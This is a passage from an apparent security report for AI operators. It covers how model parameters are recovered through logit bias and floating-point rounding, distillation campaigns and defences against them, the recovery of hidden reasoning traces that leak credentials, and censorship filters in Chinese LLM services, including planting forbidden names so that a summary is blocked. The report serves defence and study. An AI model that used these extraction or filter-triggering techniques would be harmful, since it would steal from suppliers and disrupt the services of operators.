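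This uncertainty did not prevent the model's skill from being copied. Fine-tuning had raised its accuracy on a set of maths problems from 4.0% to 44.6%, and the researchers measured how much of that gain was recovered by copies trained from the same base model. Copies trained on the top scores for the maths prompts recovered 12%, those trained on all the scores recovered 56%, and those trained on the model's written solutions recovered 96%. The result comes from one small model and one kind of task, but it shows that a supplier can hide nearly all the scores and still have the skill copied through ordinary answers.

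Top scores can also reveal information about the input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on the top 20 logits could predict attributes of the input that nobody had asked about more accurately than chance. An operator that forwards its supplier's scores to users may therefore leak information about the hidden context. The shop's customers don't need these scores, so its client should drop them.

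An interface that returns no scores can still leak them if it lets users bias the logits. The attacker raises a token's bias until the model outputs that token, and the bias needed shows how far the token's logit was below the highest one. This takes several queries per token. It reveals only the differences between logits, because adding the same number to every logit would not change which token the model outputs.

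*Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) shows that computer rounding can also reveal the missing number. A calculator that keeps three digits can show both 9.98 and 9.99, but above 10 it shows only tenths. The standard 32-bit number format likewise becomes coarser at each power of two. For example, the logits 30 and 28 give the same probabilities as 29.875 and 27.875. But if carefully chosen biases raise the first pair to 32 and the second pair to just below it, the scores round differently, and a different token can get the highest score. An attacker who knows the rough range of the logits can recover the exact values of two of them in at most 52 queries.

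The method worked on all 128 test inputs in each of three widely used programs for running models (vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp). Chen and Gong also extracted the complete final layer of a tiny model with a vocabulary of 512 tokens and a width of 64, again up to an unknown matrix. That took about 1.4 million token choices for 96 inputs, nearly all of them to find the differences between logits. A commercial model's vocabulary is about 200 times larger, so a similar attack would take far more token choices. Chen and Gong ran the models on their own machines and did not attack a commercial service.

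### What limits on scores cost honest users

The defences take away features that customers use:

| Measure | Effect on parameter recovery | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Stops the known ways of recovering all the scores | Customers can't steer the choice of tokens |
| Replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens | Stops the 2024 attack | Customers can forbid tokens but not favour them |
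| Allow logit bias or log-probabilities, but not both together | Makes the attack about ten times as expensive | Software that needs both stops working |
| Add random noise to the scores | Forces the attacker to make more queries | Scores and some answers become less accurate |
| Subtract the highest logit before adding any bias | Hides the number that rounding leaks, but not the differences | Almost none |

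Developers use logit bias to block unwanted words or to keep output in a required format. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) describes a way to adapt a model by learning a fixed set of biases, which helps customers who cannot change the model's weights.

Limiting the number of biased queries per prompt would preserve some of these uses. But the limit must not depend on the model's width, or anyone who discovered the limit would learn the width. Attackers can also split the queries among several accounts, and the supplier would have to pool records of its customers' queries to link those accounts.

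The noise needs careful calibration. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding it only for accounts that the supplier suspects of copying, and setting it to reduce the model's accuracy to a chosen level. A level of 80% of normal accuracy, for example, would lower Llama-3.1-8B's score on a standard test from 67% to about 54%. An attacker can average the noise away by repeating the same query, but reducing its variance to a hundredth takes at least 100 queries per input. If the supplier instead fixes the noise for each input, exact repeats do not help.

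This guarantee covers the recovery of scores for one input. It does not set a minimum effort for copying a model, because an attacker can combine information from many inputs. A supplier that wrongly suspects an honest customer would also sell that customer worse answers, perhaps without saying so.

Chen and Gong's correction affects customers much less. When the highest logit was subtracted first, the correction did not change the top-ranked token in any of 9,216 random bias settings. It changed that token in 369 of 3,168 settings chosen to be very close to a tie, which few customers would notice. But an attacker could still find the differences between logits and use them for the older attack.

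Removing scores altogether stops customers from using them to check which model they are getting. The check works because each model's logits lie in their own *d*-dimensional space. If the logits for a prompt change but the space does not, the supplier may have changed a hidden prompt or fine-tuned part of the model. If the space changes too, the supplier has altered or replaced the final layer. Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2024 that this benefit outweighs the harm from the leak. Their argument is fair for customers who buy through gateways and cannot otherwise tell which model answered them.

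### How far attacks reach into deeper layers

Without *G*, the attacker does not fully know even the final layer. Most models scale the hidden state to a fixed length before the final multiplication, which puts all hidden states on a sphere. The multiplication stretches this sphere into an ellipsoid. Fitting the ellipsoid to enough logit vectors determines *G* except for an unknown rotation or reflection, which leaves about half of its *d*² numbers undetermined. The fit requires *d*(*d* + 3)/2 vectors, or about 8.4 million when *d* is 4,096.

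Finlayson and colleagues (2025) estimated that these queries would cost about $1,000 for OpenAI's small babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters. The fitting is even harder, because doubling the model's width multiplies the computing time by 64. Extrapolating from models no wider than 256, they estimated that it would take thousands of years for a typical 70-billion-parameter model. They call this extrapolation rough and cannot rule out a faster method.

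The layers before the final one are not simple multiplications, so the same algebra does not work on them. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to a second layer. Researchers have since made progress on small networks and isolated parts of models:

| Work | What it recovered | What the attacker needed |
|---|---|---|
| *Navigating the Deep* (2025) | At least 93% of the effective weights in each deeper layer of a network with eight hidden layers of 16 units | Perfect knowledge of all earlier layers |
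| *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) | Attention weights, which control how a model combines information from different tokens | A simplified model |
| *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) | The structure of a feed-forward network, the other main part of a layer | Freely chosen numerical inputs and the raw outputs |

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong, December 2026) reports the most complete result, the recovery of a whole artificial block with attention and feed-forward parts and just over a million parameters. The attack needed less than one query for every two parameters. The copy's outputs differed from the original's by at most 0.8%, even when the original used a low-precision number format. Zheng and colleagues also mention a method from November that recovers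 several layers at once, again on small artificial models.

These attacks are not yet possible through a commercial interface. The attacker in Zheng and colleagues' test knew the block's design, could feed it any numbers, and read the exact vector that came out. A customer can send only tokens, which pass through dozens of blocks before a word or a score comes back. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, considered complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters, and nothing published since has changed that. But researchers went from recovering simplified attention in January 2026 to recovering a complete block in December, so suppliers should review this judgement at least once a year.

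### What a supplier or an operator could lose

Parameter recovery is currently a small risk for a supplier. In a model with 70 billion parameters, a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,256, the final layer has about 1.05 billion parameters, or 1.5% of the total. A competitor cannot run this layer without the rest of the model. The width gives a rough idea of the model's size and running costs, which might interest a competitor, but Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence of an attacker recovering the layer.

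The supplier should still block cheap attacks, since it can't take back parameters that have leaked. It can refuse requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities, then check the restriction by trying the attack on its own service. Few researchers will have done this already, as Zhou and colleagues found that studies test defences on commercial services less than half as often as they test attacks. The supplier can also look for accounts that send millions of one-token requests with changing biases, although Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers can often evade this kind of detection.

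An operator that serves its own fine-tuned model usually has even less to lose from this attack. Suppose the shop trains an open-weight model on past support conversations. If the training leaves the final layer unchanged, an attacker who extracts that layer gets only what anyone can download. The layer would reveal which model the shop started from, but that matters mainly if the shop has kept this secret or broken the model's licence. The shop's own work is in the other layers, which the attack cannot reach, and in the answers, which every customer can already read.

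The attack cannot be carried out through the shop's chat window, because customers receive no scores and cannot set biases. The risk arises when strangers can reach the model server directly, as with the unprotected installations that Intruder found. Programs such as vLLM accept logit biases, so the shop should require a login for the server and remove bias and log-probability settings from external requests. It should also restrict access to the weight files, including any small adapter file that stores only the changes from fine-tuning. Anyone who copies that file and downloads the base model has the shop's complete model without sending any queries.

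## Detecting the copying of a model from its answers

Limits on scores and settings don't stop a competitor who only wants the model's answers. The competitor can use them for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Suppliers openly distil their own models to make small, cheap versions, but it is an attack when a competitor does it to another supplier's model without permission. The supplier can't withhold the answers, because it sells them to every customer, so it can only try to recognise the copier or make the answers less useful for training.

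### From questions to a trained copy

A copier works in four steps:

1. It chooses questions that cover the ability it wants, such as coding or medical advice.
2. It sends them through the supplier's interface, often from many accounts, and stores the answers.
3. It filters the answers, for example by running the code, checking the maths and discarding refusals.
4. It trains a model that it already has to predict the stored answers, one token at a time.

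If *x* is a question and *y₁* to *yₙ* are the tokens of the stored answer, the training reduces this quantity:

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Here *p* is the probability the copy assigns to the token that the original model produced. Each token of the answer adds one term, so a long answer provides more training signal than a short one.

Worked reasoning is valuable for this reason and for its content. If the question is what three £24 kettles cost with 10% off, the answer "£64.80" doesn't show how to get there. A written solution shows that three kettles cost £72, that a tenth of this is £7.20, and that subtracting it leaves £64.80. The copy can learn to use the same steps with other prices.

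Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, compared training a copy on a model's full solutions with training it on final answers only. Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered 10,000 questions, and Jiang trained a smaller Qwen model on the answers. The copy trained on full solutions solved 67.8% of a set of competition maths problems. The copy trained on final answers only solved 31.4%, which was worse than before the training. Removing the explanations did not lower the coding score (91.5% with them and 93.9% without), probably because a program already shows the steps of its solution.

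### What Anthropic reported

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, images |
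| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for other answers, censorship-safe replies to political questions |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies got access through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network opened another.

Anthropic identified the companies from network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic has not published the records that would let outsiders check these claims. It also has a commercial interest in stopping competitors, and it used the findings to argue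 for American export controls on chips, which it already supported.

OpenAI and Google reported attacks in the same month. Google's case involved 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. Anthropic's account is more credible because three suppliers reported similar activity, though all three have the same commercial interest.

### What the numbers mean

Dividing the exchanges by the accounts gives:

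16,000,000 ÷ 24,000 ≈ 670 exchanges per account

Spread over two months, that would be about 11 a day, which is light use for a programmer. But some accounts were much busier than average. Moonshot used only "hundreds" of them, so even with 999 it must have averaged about 3,400 exchanges on each. A limit per account might have caught Moonshot but missed most of the others.

If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens (an assumption), the total would be:

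16,000,000 × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, uses trillions of tokens, so 32 billion more would add only 0.3% for a model pretrained on 10 trillion. Later training, which teaches a model to reason, code and use tools, needs far less data. Jiang's copy learned from 10,000 answers. Anthropic counted 1,600 times as many exchanges, and even DeepSeek's 150,000 are 15 times as many. At 5 dollars per million tokens, the hypothetical price used for the shop's bill, all 32 billion would cost 160,000 dollars, which is little for a company that trains its own models.

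### How much does copying explain?

In a joint advisory on 8 September, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The six were Alibaba, StepFun, Z.AI and the three companies that Anthropic had accused. The agencies called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data.

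The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale alone doesn't show how much the models improved. The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But both came out after that period, and long after R1's release in early 2025, so they could have contributed only to later versions.

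Reuters instead reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that Chinese organisations were using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Reuters has no stake in either country's AI industry, and much of the evidence comes from the Chinese organisations themselves.

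An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers copying the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told the agency that it was one factor among several. *U.S. 'Distillation' Hype on China's AI Is Absurd* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, attributes the progress to domestic research and cites a Chinese company's prize-winning paper on processing long texts.

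A company can both do original research and copy answers, so the prize doesn't settle the question. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the copied answers, but only the accused companies could do that. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that the White House conceded in its memo on the subject that the copies lack the full capabilities of the originals. This fits the view that copying helps a company catch up cheaply but doesn't replace its other work.

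### Hiding the reasoning

A useful defence must harm the copy much more than the original model. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) expresses this as two conditions: the copy's accuracy must fall by more than a chosen amount δ, and the original's by no more than a small amount ε.

OpenAI and Anthropic already hide much of their models' reasoning and give customers summaries instead, as Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) note in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*. Users lose fairly little, because they still get a finished answer with an explanation.

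Jiang's test removed everything but the final answer from what users saw, and the original model's maths score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. Deleting the working after the model has finished should not make a correct answer wrong, so the deletion may have damaged many of the answers. If so, the copy's score of 31.4% partly reflects bad training material, and hiding the reasoning protects less than that score suggests. The method also did nothing to protect coding, which was one of the main targets of the campaigns Anthropic described.

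Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (August 2026) reported in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that they had recovered hidden reasoning from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. On 120 programming problems, most of the recovered texts were about as long as the suppliers' token counts implied. This suggests that they were nearly complete, although the researchers had no originals to compare them with.

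The finding also matters to operators, because developers often publish session logs in which the reasoning appears only as encrypted text. From 315,320 blocks of this text, Panfilov and colleagues recovered 182 passwords, keys and other credentials and 367 pieces of personal information. Some of the personal information came from the assistant's memory, not from anything the user typed in that session. The hidden reasoning could also contain harmful information that the model refused to give in its visible answer.

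The researchers told the suppliers and proposed fixes. The shop should still treat encrypted reasoning as readable and delete it from logs before sharing them.

### Altering the answers

Some defences change the model's answers. Jiang had another model paraphrase them, but the copy learned just as well, scoring 69.4% in maths under the heaviest paraphrasing. Replacing 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones reduced the copy's score only to 66.6%, but lowered the original model's maths score by nearly a quarter, which would have harmed the supplier's customers.

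Antidistillation sampling is more selective. Whenever the model chooses a token, the supplier uses a small test model to estimate which tokens would make a copy worse, and favours those. Its developers reported that copies lost about 40% of their accuracy when the original lost 20%. Libon and colleagues found that this result depended on a careless copier, and that a slightly more careful one regained much of the lost accuracy without extra queries. With the milder settings, doubling the number of queries restored almost all of it. Honest users also ask again when they get a wrong answer, so a supplier has no good reason to assume that a copier will ask only once.

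*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) changes the random numbers used to generate answers without reducing the answers' quality. A model normally chooses at random among likely tokens, so asking a question twice produces two different answers. The supplier groups questions by meaning. Within each group, every account's first question gets the same random numbers, every account's second question gets another shared set, and so on. A customer with one account therefore sees the usual variety, while someone copying the model through 50 accounts gets many near-duplicates.

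When *K* accounts each send *T* queries, the standard bound on how much worse a copy does on new material than on its training data shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*KT*). In the simplest case, where all accounts ask the same questions and receive the same *T* answers, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*T*. For 50 accounts, the bound is then about seven times as large (√50).

The measured effect was smaller. Training on ordinary answers raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on school maths problems from 43.6% to 73.4%, and training on the altered ones raised it to 62.7%, so the copier kept almost two thirds of the gain. The test also favoured the defence, because the copier asked each question in ten different wordings. Someone who asked ten unrelated questions would receive fewer duplicates.

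The method produces no false alarms, because it treats every account alike. It would not affect the shop, which reaches its supplier through one account. A university that ran the same test from many accounts would get less varied answers, and Diao and colleagues suggest that suppliers offer such users separate access.

### Planting useless knowledge

Some copiers choose their next question from the terms in the last answer. Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, exploit this. Their system looks for long questions, words such as "define" and "explain", and long sessions. Once a session seems suspicious, it adds to each answer a sentence about an obsolete or marginal topic, such as an old theory of disease. If the copier asks about that topic, the answer leads to further topics of the same kind. The copier then uses its queries to collect facts that are true but nearly useless to the copy.

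Dai and Dong tested this on GPT-4.1 with questions from medicine, finance and law. After 500 queries, the copy's agreement with the original averaged 37.8%, compared with 44.0% without the defence. The system flagged none of 8,242 ordinary questions, but some heavy legitimate users came close to the alarm threshold of 0.6. The 95th percentile of their suspicion scores was as high as 0.57.

A copier can largely avoid the defence by starting new sessions. In medicine, the defence reduced agreement by 8.2 points when the copier used one session, but by only 1.1 points with 20 sessions. It also has little effect on a copier who works from a fixed list of questions. Its main advantage is that a wrongly suspected customer gets an irrelevant sentence rather than a false answer.

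### Looking for patterns in the traffic

A single copying request usually looks harmless, but thousands of them may have a pattern. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare a window of 1,500 incoming queries with earlier, normal ones. They convert each query into an embedding and calculate:

D = S(new, new) + S(normal, normal) − 2 × S(new, normal)

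*S* is the average similarity between queries from the two groups in brackets. If the new queries resemble the normal ones, *D* is close to zero. The detector raises an alarm if *D* is higher than 95% of the values obtained by comparing normal queries with each other. The supplier can set this up without examples of attacks.

The detector flagged every window made up entirely of copying queries, 93.7% of windows in which 10% of the queries were copying, and 59.0% of those in which 5% were. It wrongly flagged 0.3% of normal windows. These results are good, but they come from research datasets, not a supplier's real traffic.

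The detector's window of 1,500 requests is also too long for a single account. An average account in Anthropic's case sent only 670 requests, so the supplier would have to combine requests from several accounts. If a supplier handled 100 million requests a day and a copier sent 16 million over two months (the daily total and the period are invented), the copier would account for about 0.27% of the traffic, or four requests in a random window. The detector missed 41% of windows even when they contained 75 of the copier's requests.

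The supplier therefore has to group related accounts before it looks at their questions. Anthropic noticed shared payment methods and coordinated timing across DeepSeek's accounts. If accounts grouped this way mostly send copying requests, the detector should work well.

At this volume there would be about 67,000 windows a day, so a false-alarm rate of 0.3% would produce about 200 false alarms. Each alarm would cover 1,500 requests and would not identify the customer responsible. The false-alarm rate also depends on having reference traffic free of copying requests. When Liu and colleagues put copying requests into 5% of the reference traffic, the detector flagged 62.7% of normal windows. A supplier that starts monitoring after a copying campaign has begun could easily collect contaminated reference traffic.

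### Identity checks and bought conversations

Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that copiers most often used to set up false accounts. It has published no results, so outsiders cannot tell how many copiers the tighter checks stopped or how many honest applicants they turned away.

A check at sign-up can't prevent a verified customer from reselling access. Someone copying a model may not need access at all, because they can buy conversations that other people have already had with it. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes this route as harder to stop than direct attacks. The questions come from real users asking for their own purposes, so the traffic doesn't look unusual to a detector.

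The defences compare as follows:

| Defence | Reported effect on the copy | Effect on honest users | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all reasoning (Jiang) | Maths 31.4% instead of 67.8%, coding unharmed | Very large loss in maths | Results may reflect damaged answers |
| Favour harmful tokens (Libon and colleagues) | About 40% less accurate at first | About 20% less accurate answers | A more careful copier regains most of the loss |
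| Share random numbers (Diao and colleagues) | School maths 62.7% instead of 73.4% | None with one account | Weaker against varied questions |
| Plant useless knowledge (Dai and Dong) | Agreement 6.2 points lower | 0 of 8,242 questions flagged | Many short sessions |
| Monitor traffic (Liu and colleagues) | 59% to 100% of windows detected | 0.3% of windows flagged | Diluted traffic, contaminated reference |
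| Check identities (Anthropic) | No published result | No published result | Resold access and bought conversations |

Grouping accounts and monitoring their traffic is probably the best starting point for a supplier, because it leaves the answers unchanged and can stop a copying campaign early. Shared random numbers would be a sensible addition, since they work to some extent against accounts that the monitoring misses.

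### Theft, breach of contract or ordinary practice?

American officials treat large-scale distillation as theft. A House committee has advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, according to IIPLA's *Policy Experts Urge Measured Response to Chinese AI Model Distillation Practices*. The argument is that a copier gets the benefit of years of research for the price of the queries, which leaves less reason to pay for the research. Anthropic adds that copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons. This is plausible, since a copier has a strong reason to remove refusals from the answers used for training.

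China's commerce ministry rejects the accusation. In July it complained of double standards and "AI hegemony", according to MLex's *China warns US against sanctions on Chinese AI companies over model distillation* (2026). In talks with the United States that month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported. The day after the security agencies' advisory, the ministry called distillation a normal technical and commercial matter, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

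The technique is common. Stanford researchers trained their Alpaca model on 52,000 answers from an OpenAI model. The security agencies' list of models that Moonshot copied includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. The charge of double standards has some merit, because suppliers trained their own models on a great deal of writing without asking the people who wrote it.

But a general defence of distillation does not justify using false accounts. The clearest complaint against the three companies in Anthropic's report is that they broke Anthropic's terms of service and evaded its ban on sales to China. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models. "Breach of contract" therefore describes most of the reported conduct better than "theft", since the supplier still has its model and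 somebody paid for many of the answers.

A contract binds only those who agree to it, so a company that buys conversations from a reseller may have made no promise to the supplier. A supplier that encrypts its model's hidden reasoning can argue that the reasoning is a trade secret. This is much harder to argue for answers that any customer can buy.

### What an operator should do

An operator with its own specialised model is most at risk, because a narrow subject takes fewer questions to cover. In Dai and Dong's test, a copy trained on the answers to 500 queries, with no defence in place, agreed with GPT-4.1 on 62.3% of one set of medical exam questions. A script could send that many queries in an afternoon. The copy could have answered some of the exam questions without this training, so the figure overstates what it learned.

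Suppose 5,000 questions cover most of a medical assistant's knowledge. With a limit of 100 questions a day, one account would need 50 days to ask them all, but 50 accounts could finish in a day. The operator should therefore require a login, apply its limits to groups of accounts that share a payment method or network, and save a sample of trusted customers' traffic for later comparison. It should return the answer and the explanation users need, without scores or internal reasoning. It can also keep its most valuable data in a database that the model searches, so that a copy of the model soon goes out of date.

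The security agencies recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers. A medical operator should not do this, because a wrongly suspected clinic could act on a worse answer. It can instead slow the account down and ask the customer to explain the traffic. The operator's terms should forbid training models on the answers, and it should keep the logs it would need to prove a breach.

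Copying is mainly a risk to the supplier if the operator adds only a prompt and some tools to a general model. A competitor who wants that model's abilities can get them more cheaply from the supplier than through the shop's chat window. The shop's spending limit also makes large-scale copying impractical. At about five order questions a day, one user would need 3.2 million days to ask 16 million.

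Copying still matters to the shop for two reasons. If someone copies the model through the shop's chat window, the supplier could suspend the shop's account, as it could over fraud. The shop may also break the supplier's terms if it saves the model's answers and uses them to train a cheaper model of its own, so it should read those terms first.

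## Checking a model for censorship

An operator that builds on a model inherits its supplier's decisions about what the model will discuss, often without knowing what they are. This matters most for products such as a news service, but it can also affect products such as a travel app. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked DeepSeek for advice on visiting the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and the model refused. They think this may be because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

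*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hard censorship, an open refusal or block, from soft censorship, which leaves out or plays down information without saying so. Noels and colleagues use the word "censorship" without assuming intent, because a tester who sees only the answers usually can't tell why something is missing. Pan and Xu use it only for restrictions that a government requires. The broader usage is more practical for an assessor, since the customer loses the information whatever the reason.

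### How a product comes to withhold information

Law is the most visible cause of censorship. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. As Pan and Xu summarise them, Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites separatism or harms the nation's image. Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms with the internet regulator before launch. By the regulator's count, 238 services did so in 2024. Article 21 makes violations punishable under existing laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. The regulator also audits models' answers to political questions, and during a 2025 campaign it reported that companies had improved their filters for politically sensitive content.

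The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has proposed applying the existing ban on deceptive business practices to AI models whose answers are secretly steered. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is open for comment until 31 July. As Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains, the FTC reasons that customers expect accurate and objective answers, so a company that deliberately steers its model towards undisclosed goals may be deceiving them. Errors that result from the technology's limits generally don't count as deception. A company can reduce its risk with a prominent notice, but not with one buried in its terms of service. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) also criticises Colorado's AI law, which it believes pushes companies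 to alter answers for ideological reasons, and argues that federal law overrides such laws where they conflict.

Critics see the proposal as government pressure on suppliers. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three American advocacy groups, argue that no model has a neutral version for its developer to return to, because developers make choices throughout training. A regulator that judged a model's accuracy would therefore be judging its viewpoint. The groups compare the proposal to an agency ordering newspapers to change their editorial practices or print a disclaimer. They also point out that the proposal stems from a presidential order that builds on an earlier one listing disfavoured ideas, such as systemic racism. A later government could use the same power against answers about vaccines or the climate. The National Consumer Law Center objects in *Proposed Policy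 Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that the FTC treats the correction of discrimination as a distortion of the truth.

There is a reasonable case for some consumer protection here. FDD, a think tank, notes in its comment to the FTC, *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), that people now rely on AI for financial, legal and medical guidance. But the FTC has shown little evidence of the problem it describes. Calvert (2026) points out in *Chilling Political Dissent* that all but one of the agency's examples are hypothetical.

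A supplier may also withhold information without a government order. It may forbid its model to discuss politicians to avoid accusations of bias, or train the model on text that a government has already shaped. A study in *Nature* in May 2026 examined the second possibility. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the researchers found Chinese state-controlled media in training data, and that five American models could reproduce distinctive phrases from it at rates of 3% to nearly 10%. The researchers then trained Llama 2 on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state. Nearly 80% of the time, the newly trained model's answers were more favourable to Beijing than the original model's.

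The researchers could not retrain the commercial models, so they asked them the same political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in between. This is weaker evidence than the retraining, because Chinese and English texts differ in many ways besides state control. Tang (2026) reports in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* that the researchers found no sign that any government had deliberately tried to influence chatbots. The models tested are old, but newer ones may well have the same weakness if their suppliers still train them on text from the open web.

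An attacker can make a product withhold information by planting text that causes it to ignore a source or refuse to answer. How easily this works depends on where the product's filters are.

### Is this a security problem?

Many security teams would leave censorship to the lawyers and the people who set content policy. Censorship doesn't involve a break-in, and if the model behaves as intended, the supplier has no flaw to patch. Security training doesn't help anyone decide whether an answer about Taiwan is incomplete or merely cautious. In some countries the law requires the filtering, so a security team that removed it could cause the operator to break the law.

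On the other hand, security teams are responsible for the integrity and availability of information, and censorship can damage both. If a purchased database silently dropped certain records, the operator would want its security staff to investigate, even if the vendor had done it on purpose. Political training may also affect unrelated work, such as writing code. And if strangers can trigger a refusal, they can disable part of the product.

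The people responsible for the product can decide whether to accept restrictions that the supplier has documented. The security team should handle undocumented restrictions and refusals that outsiders can trigger, because finding and limiting them requires testing and code changes.

### Where the filters sit

Training alone does not make a model refuse reliably, so Chinese services add separate filters. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) located these filters in five services in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 questions likely to trigger censorship, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. In March 2025 they asked each service every question five times, with web search on. They also decrypted the traffic between their browser and the service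 to see at what stage a block occurred.

A service can block a question before doing anything else. It can also block during or after the web search, before the answer begins, or while the model is writing the answer. The table gives the number of questions, out of 80 in each language, that a service blocked at least once:

| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese | Where it blocked |
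|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | Input (only once), search, output |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | 37 | 39 | 41 | Input, search, output |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | Input, search, output |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 16 | 24 | 22 | Input, output |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 3 | 5 | 6 | Input, output |

If an input filter in DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question once, it did so in all five runs. Output filters were much less consistent. Of the 349 questions they blocked at least once, they blocked only 29 (8%) in all five runs, probably because the model words its answer differently each time and only some versions contain something the filter forbids. A tester who asks each question once will miss many of these blocks. If an output filter stops 40% of the answers to a question, a single run has a 60% chance of missing the block, while five runs have about an 8% chance (0.6⁵).

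Users may not realise that an answer has been blocked. In one case, Qwen's server sent a complete answer to "Who is the leader of China?", but the page replaced it with an error message. Baidu-Chat sometimes displayed only the first word or two of an answer that had arrived in full. An operator who saw only these pages might suspect a faulty connection. Doubao's refusals looked like ordinary replies.

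The language of the question also mattered, though not always as expected. Qwen's input filter stopped two of the three English questions about disputed sovereignty, but Qwen usually answered the same two when they were asked in Chinese. A product with customers in several languages needs testing in each language.

The questions were chosen to cause trouble, so the table doesn't show how often ordinary questions fail. The services have also changed since March 2025. The finding that input filters are consistent and output filters are erratic will probably last longest, because it follows from how the two kinds of filter work.

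### Refusals that an attacker triggers

An output filter reacts to the words in an answer, regardless of who supplied them. DeepSeek's filter, for instance, blocked the answer to the question about China's leader in at least four of five runs in every language, apparently because the answer contained Xi Jinping's name. An attacker might exploit this by placing a forbidden name in text that the product will summarise. A dishonest seller could put one in a review of a rival's kettle, or a propagandist could add one to the comments under a news article. The filter would then block any summary that included the name.

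This attack needs no instruction for the model to follow, so a detector that looks for planted instructions could miss it. The same approach might also work with the misuse filters that suppliers use in many countries. If a planted passage resembled a recipe for a weapon, the filter might block an innocent customer's request for a summary.

Some of Ablove and colleagues' results suggest that material from outside can lead to blocks, although they did not study attackers. When DeepSeek searched the web, it answered only 22.4% of the questions that had passed the input filter, compared with 88.3% when it did not search. Most blocks after a search came while the model was writing. However, DeepSeek searched for only about 15% of the questions, and these may have been the ones most likely to go unanswered anyway. Results from sites that China blocks did not lead to unusually many refusals straight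 after the search, so the filters did not simply react to forbidden websites.

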